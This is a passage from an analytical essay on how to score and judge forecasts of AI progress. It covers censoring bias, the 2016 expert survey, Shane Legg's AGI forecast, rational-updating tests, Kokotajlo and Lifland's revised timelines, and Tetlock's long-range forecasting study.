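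Another popular measure, concordance, measures only how well the order of events matches the order the forecaster expected. Higher scores are better, but Rindt and colleagues constructed a false distribution that scored 0.749 while the true one scored 0.541. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to stop relying on this kind of measure, and counts a score as proper only if it stays proper under every possible pattern of censoring.

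### The bias from counting only arrivals

It is tempting to wait until milestones arrive and score only those, since their dates are known. This favours forecasters who expect everything early.

Suppose the three forecasters gave the same probabilities for 100 independent milestones and the wide forecaster was right about all of them. We should expect 20 to arrive by the end of 2027 and 60 by the end of 2035. The average logarithmic scores would be:

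| Milestones scored | Narrow | Wide | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, the 20 that arrived | 0.74 | 2.32 | 4.32 |
| End of 2027, all 100 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| End of 2035, the 60 that arrived | 2.02 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| End of 2035, all 100 | 2.94 | 1.92 | 2.28 |

An evaluator who ignored the milestones that had not arrived would rank the narrow forecaster first even after eleven years, although that forecaster ranks last when all 100 are counted. Ignoring them would work no better if the late forecaster were right. Five milestones would then arrive by the end of 2027, each favouring the narrow forecaster by 12 to 1. The 95 that had not arrived would easily outweigh those five if the evaluator counted them.

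Calibration checks have the same bias. Every milestone that has arrived by the end of 2027 must fall below the wide forecaster's 20th percentile, because the higher percentiles are dates still in the future. If a chart shows only the milestones that have arrived, even a perfect forecaster would seem to have given dates that were far too late.

### Probability on "never"

Suppose the late forecaster splits their remaining 30% into 10% for dates after 2050 and 20% for "never". A second forecaster gives the same probabilities for every date up to 2050 but puts the whole 30% on later dates. Whichever score we use, events before the end of 2050 can't show which forecast is better. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes the Brier score as vacuous for dates beyond the cut-off.

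An arrival after 2050 would favour the twin by 3 to 1 if both forecasters had spread their later probability over the same dates in the same proportions. Continued absence would slowly favour the late forecaster, but waiting could never confirm "never". Someone who had put the 20% on the years after 2200 would still be level with the late forecaster in 2200. "Never" can be confirmed only if the milestone becomes impossible, as when somebody disproves a conjecture that AI was supposed to prove.

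The technology's arrival is strong evidence against a forecast that put a large probability on "never". A forecaster who gave "never" 90% had only 10% left for all dates, so a rival who divided 100% among those dates in the same proportions gave the actual date 10 times the probability. If the forecaster had given "never" 20%, the ratio would be only 1.25. A modest probability on "never" therefore lowers a forecaster's score only slightly if the technology arrives, and can't be confirmed if it never does.

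### Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. For each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, they estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave the median answers a Brier score in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He included the tasks AI could not yet do, which avoided the bias towards early dates that comes from scoring only the tasks it can already do.

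The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to get AI to do it and succeed in less than a year. Levermore therefore took the probability experts had given that each task would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey, and checked whether any laboratory had publicly shown the ability by a year after that. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9.

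He used only the three probabilities in the survey, and generally rounded down. If the experts gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he scored them as having said 10%. This produces the following record:

| Probability used | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The experts' Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Levermore also calculated that they would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29). He concluded that they had done fairly well, and that readers should trust their unresolved forecasts slightly more.

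The evidence for this is thin. AI reached 31% of the milestones, and someone who gave each one a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, though nobody knew in 2016 what that share would be. Levermore also shuffled the experts' forecasts among the milestones to test whether the experts had known which would come first. His single shuffle gave a score of 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so knowing the order improved the experts' score by less than his comparison suggests.

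Levermore thought rounding was unfair to the experts, but the rounding made little difference. If we draw straight lines between the experts' three dates and read off the probability at five and a half years, the score is about 0.22.

Verdicts on individual milestones changed the score more. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed his mind about two milestones within days. He decided that AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Starcraft, which left the score unchanged because the experts had given that milestone a 50% chance. He also decided that AI could explain its moves in a computer game, which raised the score to 0.21. If he had also counted writing a good high-school history essay as achieved, the score would have been 0.24, and the experts would have done worse than someone who gave every milestone the same probability, equal to the share of milestones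 achieved.

The milestones were also far from independent. At a correlation of 0.3, 32 results carry about as much information as three independent ones. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics, so part of the good overall score came from errors that offset each other.

The score also depends on how the survey question was worded. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, their median answer was ten. When they were asked for the probability that it would do so within ten years, their median answer was 27.5%. If AI missed that deadline, the first answer would get a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.08. If AI met it, the first would still get 0.25, but the second would get 0.53.

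### A lopsided count of early and late

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same survey by its median dates. He found that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later, and called the experts' overall view of progress "just right".

A milestone can count as early as soon as it arrives, but as late only after its median date has passed. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026, which was still in the future when Alexander wrote in 2023. The count left out milestones with the same median date that had not yet arrived. Even a perfect forecaster should therefore expect more early results than late ones at that point, so a tie is weak evidence that the experts were somewhat too optimistic. Levermore's comparison of 9 expected milestones with 10 reached is a better check because it covers all 32 milestones.

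The problem is worse for Grace's 2022 repeat of the survey. Alexander counted nine milestones that had come early and none late, but none could have been late because the earliest median date was 2024.

He had better evidence against the 2022 experts. By his count, eight of the nine arrived at a time the experts had given less than a 10% chance. If all 32 milestones were independent and each had a 10% chance, eight or more would arrive only about 1% of the time. However, ChatGPT accounted for five, so this was closer to one large surprise than to eight. AI had also reached some of the others before the survey. The experts' median date for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027, but a poker program had met that milestone in 2019. That mistake was about what AI could already do, so it is poor evidence of how well the experts could forecast.

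### What has changed by 2026

Fifteen of the 32 median dates in the original survey fell in 2026, which was also the deadline for the questions about the chance of success within ten years. A new scoring would therefore have much more evidence to use than Levermore did.

At least one of his verdicts needs another look. He counted AI as unable to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, for which the experts' median date was 2066. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A strict judge might object that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. If the proof counts, the milestone arrived forty years before the median date, at the start of the experts' 80% interval of 2026 to 2106. They had given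 it a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. They scored a nearly perfect 0.01 on this milestone in 2023, but with the same 10% they would score 0.81 at the end of 2026.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These forecasts were on different questions from those of 2016, so their errors don't overturn Levermore's result, but they make it harder to treat the good match of 2023 as typical.

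### Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a probability distribution over dates early enough that much of it has passed. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. Trying to be more precise, he now gave a mode of about 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011. He described it as log-normal, a bell shape on a logarithmic scale with a long tail of late dates, and made it conditional on nothing like a nuclear war happening.

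A log-normal curve that starts in 2012 with that mode and mean assigns only about 8% to 2025 itself. Although Legg named 2025 as the most likely year, his forecast implied odds of more than ten to one against it. The same curve puts roughly half its probability before the end of 2026. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, a rival forecast can have assigned that outcome at most about twice the probability that Legg's did.

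Suppose that when Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, someone else had given it 10%. Its failure to arrive by then would favour the second forecast by 1.8 to 1, whereas its arrival would have favoured Legg's by 5 to 1. The years since 2011 therefore can't show that Legg's forecast was bad, though they do count against anyone who was nearly certain of an earlier date.

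The end of 2036 will be a harder test of Legg's forecast. His 2009 interval leaves only a 10% probability outside it, or about 5% after 2036 if he divided the remainder equally. But in an interview from around 2011, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. By those figures, it would be much less surprising if the technology hadn't arrived by the end of 2036. A critic would have to choose now which version to score, while the result is still unknown.

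Legg also made predictions for earlier dates. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. The fastest machine in 2020 reached a little under half that speed, and another passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. In 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019 AI had learned versions of each ability, but mostly in separate systems. DeepMind's Gato, which combined several of them, appeared in 2022. Both predictions were a few years early, a small error for forecasts made roughly a decade ahead, but he attached no probabilities to them, so they can't be scored in the same way as his dates.

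Whether human-level AI has arrived also depends on what Legg meant by it, and the 2009 post doesn't define it. He has since defined a lower threshold, minimal AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, this is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, would follow three to six years later. In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* quoted him as "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He also called it premature to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so.

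If the executives are right, human-level AI arrived within about a year of Legg's mode, and his forecast was remarkably good. In 2009 he predicted that sceptics would deny the arrival of human-level AI when it came, but he is now among those who say it has not arrived, so on his own view the forecast is still censored.

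## What revisions reveal about a forecaster

Legg left his 2009 forecast unchanged when he returned to it in 2011, but most people who publish dates for AI keep revising them. Critics complain that forecasters can avoid being proved wrong by moving the predicted year whenever it gets close. Forecasters reply that new evidence ought to change their dates. Probability theory offers a way to tell revisions that respond to evidence from evasive ones, but it applies to probabilities for a fixed date, and most forecasters publish median dates instead.

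### Why the direction should be unpredictable

Suppose someone gives a technology a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but expects that a year from now they will, on average, be saying 50%. They then already have reason to say 50%. If forecasters revise by the rules of probability, the average of the probabilities they might give later must equal the one they give now. This is the **martingale property**:

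E[πₜ₊₁ | what is known at time t] = πₜ

Here πₜ is the probability the forecaster gives at time t that the event happens by a fixed date, and E is the average over everything that might be learned next.

The property rules out a predictable average change, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes a person who puts the danger of an AI catastrophe at 42% and has an 80% chance of raising that figure when the next model comes out. This is consistent if, for example, they think the model is 80% likely to be alarmingly capable, and would put the danger at 50% in that case and 10% otherwise. The expected change is zero because the 80% chance of an 8-point rise offsets the 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

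The property also limits how far people can expect their forecasts to move. Someone who says 10% can expect to say 20% later with a probability of at most 50%, because a 50% chance of saying 20% accounts for the whole 10%. In general, the chance of rising from p to q is at most p/q. Carlsmith adds that none of this is a reason to keep an old figure just to be consistent. A person who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake.

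Economists have tested whether professional forecasters' revisions are unpredictable, so that the last one is no guide to the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 revisions and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked large, rapid changes. Such forecasters change their forecasts too little at a time, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of AI forecasts complain about.

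A run of revisions in one direction can also have an innocent cause. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that people still learning how a slowly changing process works may revise the same way for years, in a pattern that looks predictable afterwards but that they could not have predicted at the time.

### Why median dates drift later

The martingale property does not hold for median dates. Every day without the milestone removes some early dates from the distribution, so the median moves later even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. For the three invented forecasters, we can work out the new figures by dropping 2025–27 and scaling up what remains to 100%:

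| Forecaster | Median on 1 January 2025 | Median at the end of 2027 if the milestone has not arrived | Chance of arrival by the end of 2035, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | mid-2027 | mid-2030 | 95%, then 88% |
| Wide | mid-2033 | end of 2035 | 60%, then 50% |
| Late | mid-2043 | mid-2044 | 30%, then 26% |

The wide forecaster has 80% of the original probability left, split equally among four ranges. Rescaled to total 100%, each range gets 25%, and the median falls at the end of 2035. The median has moved by two and a half years even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The narrow forecaster looks even worse, because they said in 2025 that the milestone was about two and a half years away and say the same three years later.

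The probabilities in the last column obey the martingale property. In 2025 the wide forecaster saw a 20% chance that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2027, raising the figure to 100%, and an 80% chance that it would not, lowering the figure to 50%. The weighted average is 60%, the same as the starting figure. The median date does not have this property. Arrival in 2025–27 would bring it forward by seven years on average, and non-arrival would push it back by two and a half, so the wide forecaster should expect it to move later by about 0.6 years.

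Readers can check whether a forecaster has changed their mind by removing the dates that have passed from the old distribution and comparing the result with the new forecast. If the narrow forecaster announces a median of mid-2030 at the end of 2027, the median has moved only because time has passed. A median of 2035 would mean they had changed their mind, and a reader could ask what evidence had changed it. If the wide forecaster still said mid-2033, they would also have changed their mind, towards earlier dates.

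Rational revisions to a date forecast can look very lopsided. A reply under *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gives the example of a person who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years. Their probability typically falls by about a tenth of a percentage point a week, and they make a large revision only if the catastrophe happens.

### How much a forecaster should move

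A forecaster can also revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test for this. They measure two things. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability:

Σ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

If a forecaster gives an event probability π, the uncertainty in that forecast is π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in π. If the forecaster revises rationally, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so forecasters who keep revising should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

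The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty comes to

(2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

The first bracket is already known when the forecaster gives πₜ, and the martingale property makes the second bracket zero on average, so their product is also zero on average.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the result. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

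Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone these probabilities over time: 50%, 30%, 50%, 30%, 50%. Each of the four changes is 0.2, and its square is 0.04, so the movement is 0.16. The uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen. The forecaster has moved by 0.16 more than a rational one would on average.

Repeated swings between 50% and 30% look bad, but a rational forecaster could easily produce them by chance. A forecaster at 50% has at most a 5/7 chance of falling to 30%, because if the chance were higher, the average forecast would be below 50% even if it rose to 100% in all other cases. The chance of then returning from 30% to 50% is at most 3/5. One round trip therefore has a chance of at most 3/7, and two have a chance of at most 18%. Four have a chance of at most about 3%, but that counts as a refutation only if the critic named the pattern beforehand.

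Much more movement is needed if no pattern was named in advance. In the working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 33 moves between 30% and 50%.

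### What the test found in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three kinds of forecaster. The first was a group of 3,408 volunteers, who gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors probably don't explain the excess, because the typical error near 50% would need to have been about 13 percentage points.

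People who showed excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to show it in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who forecast more often than average. A reader who can see many of someone's revisions could therefore learn something about how that person generally responds to news.

The baseball site Fangraphs recalculates each team's chance of winning after every play, and its estimates moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Betfair's prices came closest to rational revision, although they combine many people's beliefs.

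The volunteers' 20% is an average, so it may hide errors in both directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters regularly see weak evidence, such as benchmark scores for each new model, and occasionally see much stronger evidence. If they are like the people in these studies, they revise too much after ordinary releases and too little after real surprises.

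### What the test misses

A forecaster can pass the test by never revising before the answer is known. Someone who stays at 50% until then always has a total movement of exactly 0.25, as the theory requires. Revisions that start from 50% also have no effect on the result, because the first bracket in the formula is then zero. In the sequence above, only the two moves from 30% back to 50% count against the forecaster.

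It is also impossible to prove from a single sequence of forecasts that a forecaster revised too little. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe first, and the chance of a gaffe on any given day is tiny. In half of all cases no gaffe happens, and a rational observer's probability rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero.

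Calibration is separate from how much a forecaster's probabilities move. A person who remembers only the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated even though their probabilities swing back and forth far too much, because a calibration check compares one probability from each sequence with the outcome and ignores the rest.

The test's most serious limit for technology forecasts is that it requires probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't call any sequence of changing estimates of a quantity irrational unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was. Published medians have the same problem, because a median that jumps from 2027 to 2031 and back could reflect large changes of mind in someone with a narrow distribution, or small ones in someone who spreads probability over decades.

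### Kokotajlo's dates from 2018 to early 2026

Few forecasters have left as full a record of revisions as Kokotajlo and Lifland. In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a history of both men's medians for AGI, by which it means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of Kokotajlo's entries were originally for other milestones:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Milestone |
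|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | AGI (reconstructed) |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | AGI (reconstructed) |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Ability to automate 99% of fully remote jobs |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI |

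The first two medians are guesses made years later. Kokotajlo actually recorded a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on Metaculus, then raised it to 40%. When the group converted these probabilities into medians, the increase of 10 percentage points became a change of twenty years because his probability was spread so thinly over the later decades.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 mostly because he changed his mind. If he had given 10% to 2025 and about 20% to each of the next three years, a 2025 without AGI would have moved the median by only about three months. He first moved it in February 2025, from 2027 to 2028, and attributed this mainly to an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He added that events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model,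 had probably shaped his intuitions.

Lifland's median followed a similar path at later dates, falling from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 and then rising to 2035 by January 2026. In July 2022 he gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2036, and by mid-2024 his median was 2035, so his probability for 2036 had risen to at least 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%. He said he made the 2022 revision because he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, but he no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2050 to 2038. Unexplained revisions like this are harder to defend than large ones because nobody can check whether they were based on new evidence.

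### From April to November 2026

The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, used a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

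The forecasters revised their forecasts mostly because of new measurements. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the group expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because one new model had impressed him. Outsiders can't check that change of threshold against data.

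In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. It also clarified what was being forecast, which had been unclear. From then on, the dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, without a government slowdown, so any comparison with older dates has to allow for this.

The large revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It concerned the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than his co-authors did, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They gave AGI, as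 the group defines it, a 35–65% chance before 2028, so at least some of them still had a median later than 2027.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and from this they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. A rival forecaster who had put it at 40% would have beaten that model by a likelihood ratio of more than 10 to 1.

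The surprise may be smaller than this suggests, because the 1.7 figure is an estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reported some disagreement within METR's team.

The update supported the new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, its median was February 2027. Several of these results rely on data or staff surveys from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues also could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong, which is a reason to doubt its new dates as well as its old ones.

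### Whether the November revision was overdue

Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that anyone who made a major revision because of METR's report was probably right to do so, but must have made a mistake earlier. Staff at AI companies had been saying for months that their internal evidence pointed to rapid progress. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for a new model. Mowshowitz said he had already made his major revisions and needed only minor ones.

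As a general rule, this criticism goes too far, because a rational forecaster will sometimes meet strong evidence and revise a forecast substantially. The criticism works only if the evidence was available when the original forecast was made. Anthropic's estimate of 1.5 came out after the August forecast, so it can't show that the group was careless in August, though it could have prompted a revision in October.

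The company researchers' statements are better support for Mowshowitz. In April, AI Futures Project noted that the researchers were "doubling down" but said it did not put too much weight on their statements. This was defensible, since other researchers expected later dates and people at AI companies may be biased towards expecting rapid progress. METR's report was new evidence partly because it came from outsiders who had seen the data. Still, a forecaster who believed the researchers only because of the report should now give such statements more weight, and their next revision will show whether they do.

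The wider record weakly supports the charge that Kokotajlo revises his forecasts too slowly. Ignoring changes of a few months or less, his dates moved earlier four times, then later three times, then earlier twice. If nine revisions were independent and equally likely to go either way, the direction would change two times or fewer about 14% of the time. The pattern resembles what Nordhaus found among economists, but it would occur by chance too often to prove anything, and the entries mix several milestones.

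The opposite charge, that Kokotajlo keeps changing his mind, is no stronger. We can roughly reconstruct his probability of AGI by the end of 2027. In January 2025 it was about 50%, since his median was 2027. In early 2026 it was below the 27% he gave for 2028, so perhaps 20%. If he was in the middle of the authors' range in November 2026, it was back to about 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has up to a 25% chance of dropping to 20% and then returning to 50%.

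In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) recommends pooling revisions across several events when there are only a few forecasts of each. To make this possible, AI Futures Project could publish every quarter its probability that each of several milestones will arrive by each of several fixed dates. Readers could then separate revisions due to a change of mind from those due to the passing of time, although the milestones would still be correlated.

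### Which version to score

Once the outcome is known, an evaluator has to decide which of a forecaster's probabilities to score. Suppose three more invented forecasters give the probability that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, and it arrives in the last week of that year:

| Forecaster | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | 1 December 2027 | Brier, first | Brier, last | Brier, average |
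|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Follower | 10% | 10% | 50% | 95% | 0.81 | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| Swinger | 60% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Scoring the first forecast rewards foresight but gives no credit for learning. It also favours people who wait to publish, so it is fair only between forecasts made at about the same time. If evaluators score the last forecast instead, the follower wins, although by December 2027 they may only have been repeating the news. The critics' complaint would be justified if evaluators always used the last forecast, because a forecaster could keep any mistake from counting by revising before the deadline.

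Averaging scores over time rewards forecasters for being right early and for correcting mistakes quickly. Evaluators usually assume that a forecast stands until the forecaster replaces it, so someone who changes their mind has a reason to say so promptly.

The average has to cover a fixed period, however, even if the milestone arrives early. Suppose a question runs for two years, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the event happens in the first year and no chance after that. If the question closes when the event happens, the forecaster's score after a "yes" is the first year's score alone, while the score after a "no" is the average of the first year and a perfect second year. This halves the penalty for a forecast that was too high, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 33% instead of 20%. If the time remaining after an early arrival is counted as a perfect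 score, the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 20%.

The logarithmic score handles revisions to date distributions more neatly. We can score each period using the forecast that was current when the period began, then multiply the probabilities together. The narrow forecaster gave 40% to the milestone not arriving by the end of 2027. If they then only remove the dates that have passed, their probability for 2028–30 becomes 62.5%. If the milestone arrives in those years, the product is 0.4 × 0.625, or 25%, exactly what they gave that range in 2025. Revising the 62.5% up to 90% would raise the product to 36%, and revising it down to 30% would lower the product to 12%. Forecasters who revise therefore still bear the loss from their earlier mistake, and they improve their score only if the revision gives more probability to what actually happens.

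How well Kokotajlo is judged to have done could depend on which version of his forecast is scored. On the rough figures above, his forecasts from January 2025 and November 2026 will each get a Brier score of about 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by the end of 2027. His forecast from early 2026 will get about 0.64 if it arrives and 0.04 if it doesn't. An admirer or critic who waits until 2028 to choose a version will be able to pick one that supports their view of him.

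## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to the long range

People who have to plan for the 2030s or 2040s can't wait to find out which forecasts about those decades were right. They can look at questions that already have answers, most of which were asked a few months or years in advance, and trust the forecasters who did well on them.

Short-range results can be used to judge long-range forecasters only if two things are true. First, people who are accurate over months or a few years must also tend to be accurate over decades, which they will be if both tasks require the same skill. Second, people who disagree about the distant future must also disagree about the near future, because otherwise near-term results can't show which of them is right.

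The correlation between forecasters' short-range and long-range accuracy measures how far skill carries over. If accuracy at each range follows a bell curve across forecasters, a correlation of 0.8 means that someone with above-average accuracy at short range has an 80% chance of being above average at long range. That chance falls to 67% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 56% at 0.2, which is little better than a coin flip. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts that run for decades, because hardly any have come due.

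Even a perfect correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy wouldn't help us choose between rival forecasters who expect the same near future. Suppose someone asks the narrow and late forecasters whether AI will score 80% on some test by the end of 2026. The narrow forecaster expects fast progress and gives it an 80% chance, while the late forecaster expects slow progress and gives it 40%. A "yes" then favours the narrow forecaster by 2 to 1, and a "no" favours the late one by 3 to 1. But the late forecaster may expect equally fast progress on tests and doubt that tests have much to do with the milestone. They might then give it a 75% chance, and a "yes" would favour the narrow forecaster by less than 1.1 to 1.

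### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Most research on forecasting skill used short-range questions. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by U.S. intelligence and called its best performers superforecasters. The tournament's questions mostly ran for one to six months.

The longest-running evidence comes from a side exercise in Tetlock's earlier work. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 potential nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. They spent about a minute on each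 country and could answer only in multiples of 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero.

Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group as specialists on borders and secession. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Topic | Years ahead | Share that happened | Specialists | Others | Someone who gave every event that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
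| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column is a demanding benchmark, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how many of the events would happen. Both groups beat it at 10 and 25 years.

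The specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons because they were better at distinguishing the changes that would happen from those that wouldn't. In Murphy's breakdown of the Brier score, the two groups were almost equally well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the discrimination (0.046 against 0.023). Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%, so the specialists weren't simply giving every country a high probability.

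On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage at any range, and everyone's scores worsened about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year. Tetlock and colleagues think the topics may explain the difference, since the engineering needed for a bomb follows firmer principles than the politics of secession.

These results give some support to the idea that forecasting skill lasts. The group that led on nuclear weapons after 5 years still led after 25, and where specialists had no early lead, they never gained one. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the nuclear results depend on only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The five-year row contains a single event, Pakistan's tests, which came a year after the 1997 forecasts. Because the forecasts were cumulative, the same tests count again at 10 and 25 years, so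 the three rows are not separate trials of skill. None of the nuclear events happened more than 18 years after a forecast.

The specialists' lead is highly statistically significant if we treat 126 combinations of country, survey and period as separate results, as Tetlock and colleagues did. But the outcomes are correlated, so the effective sample size is far smaller.

The choice of questions also favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they accept that a sceptic could call the questions easy and the period calm. They also fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100. At 100 years, the curve has nuclear specialists still beating someone who answers 50% to every question, while border forecasters would lose their lead over that person soon after 50 years. Three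 points are weak support for such a long projection, and someone who gives 50% to rare events is easy to beat.
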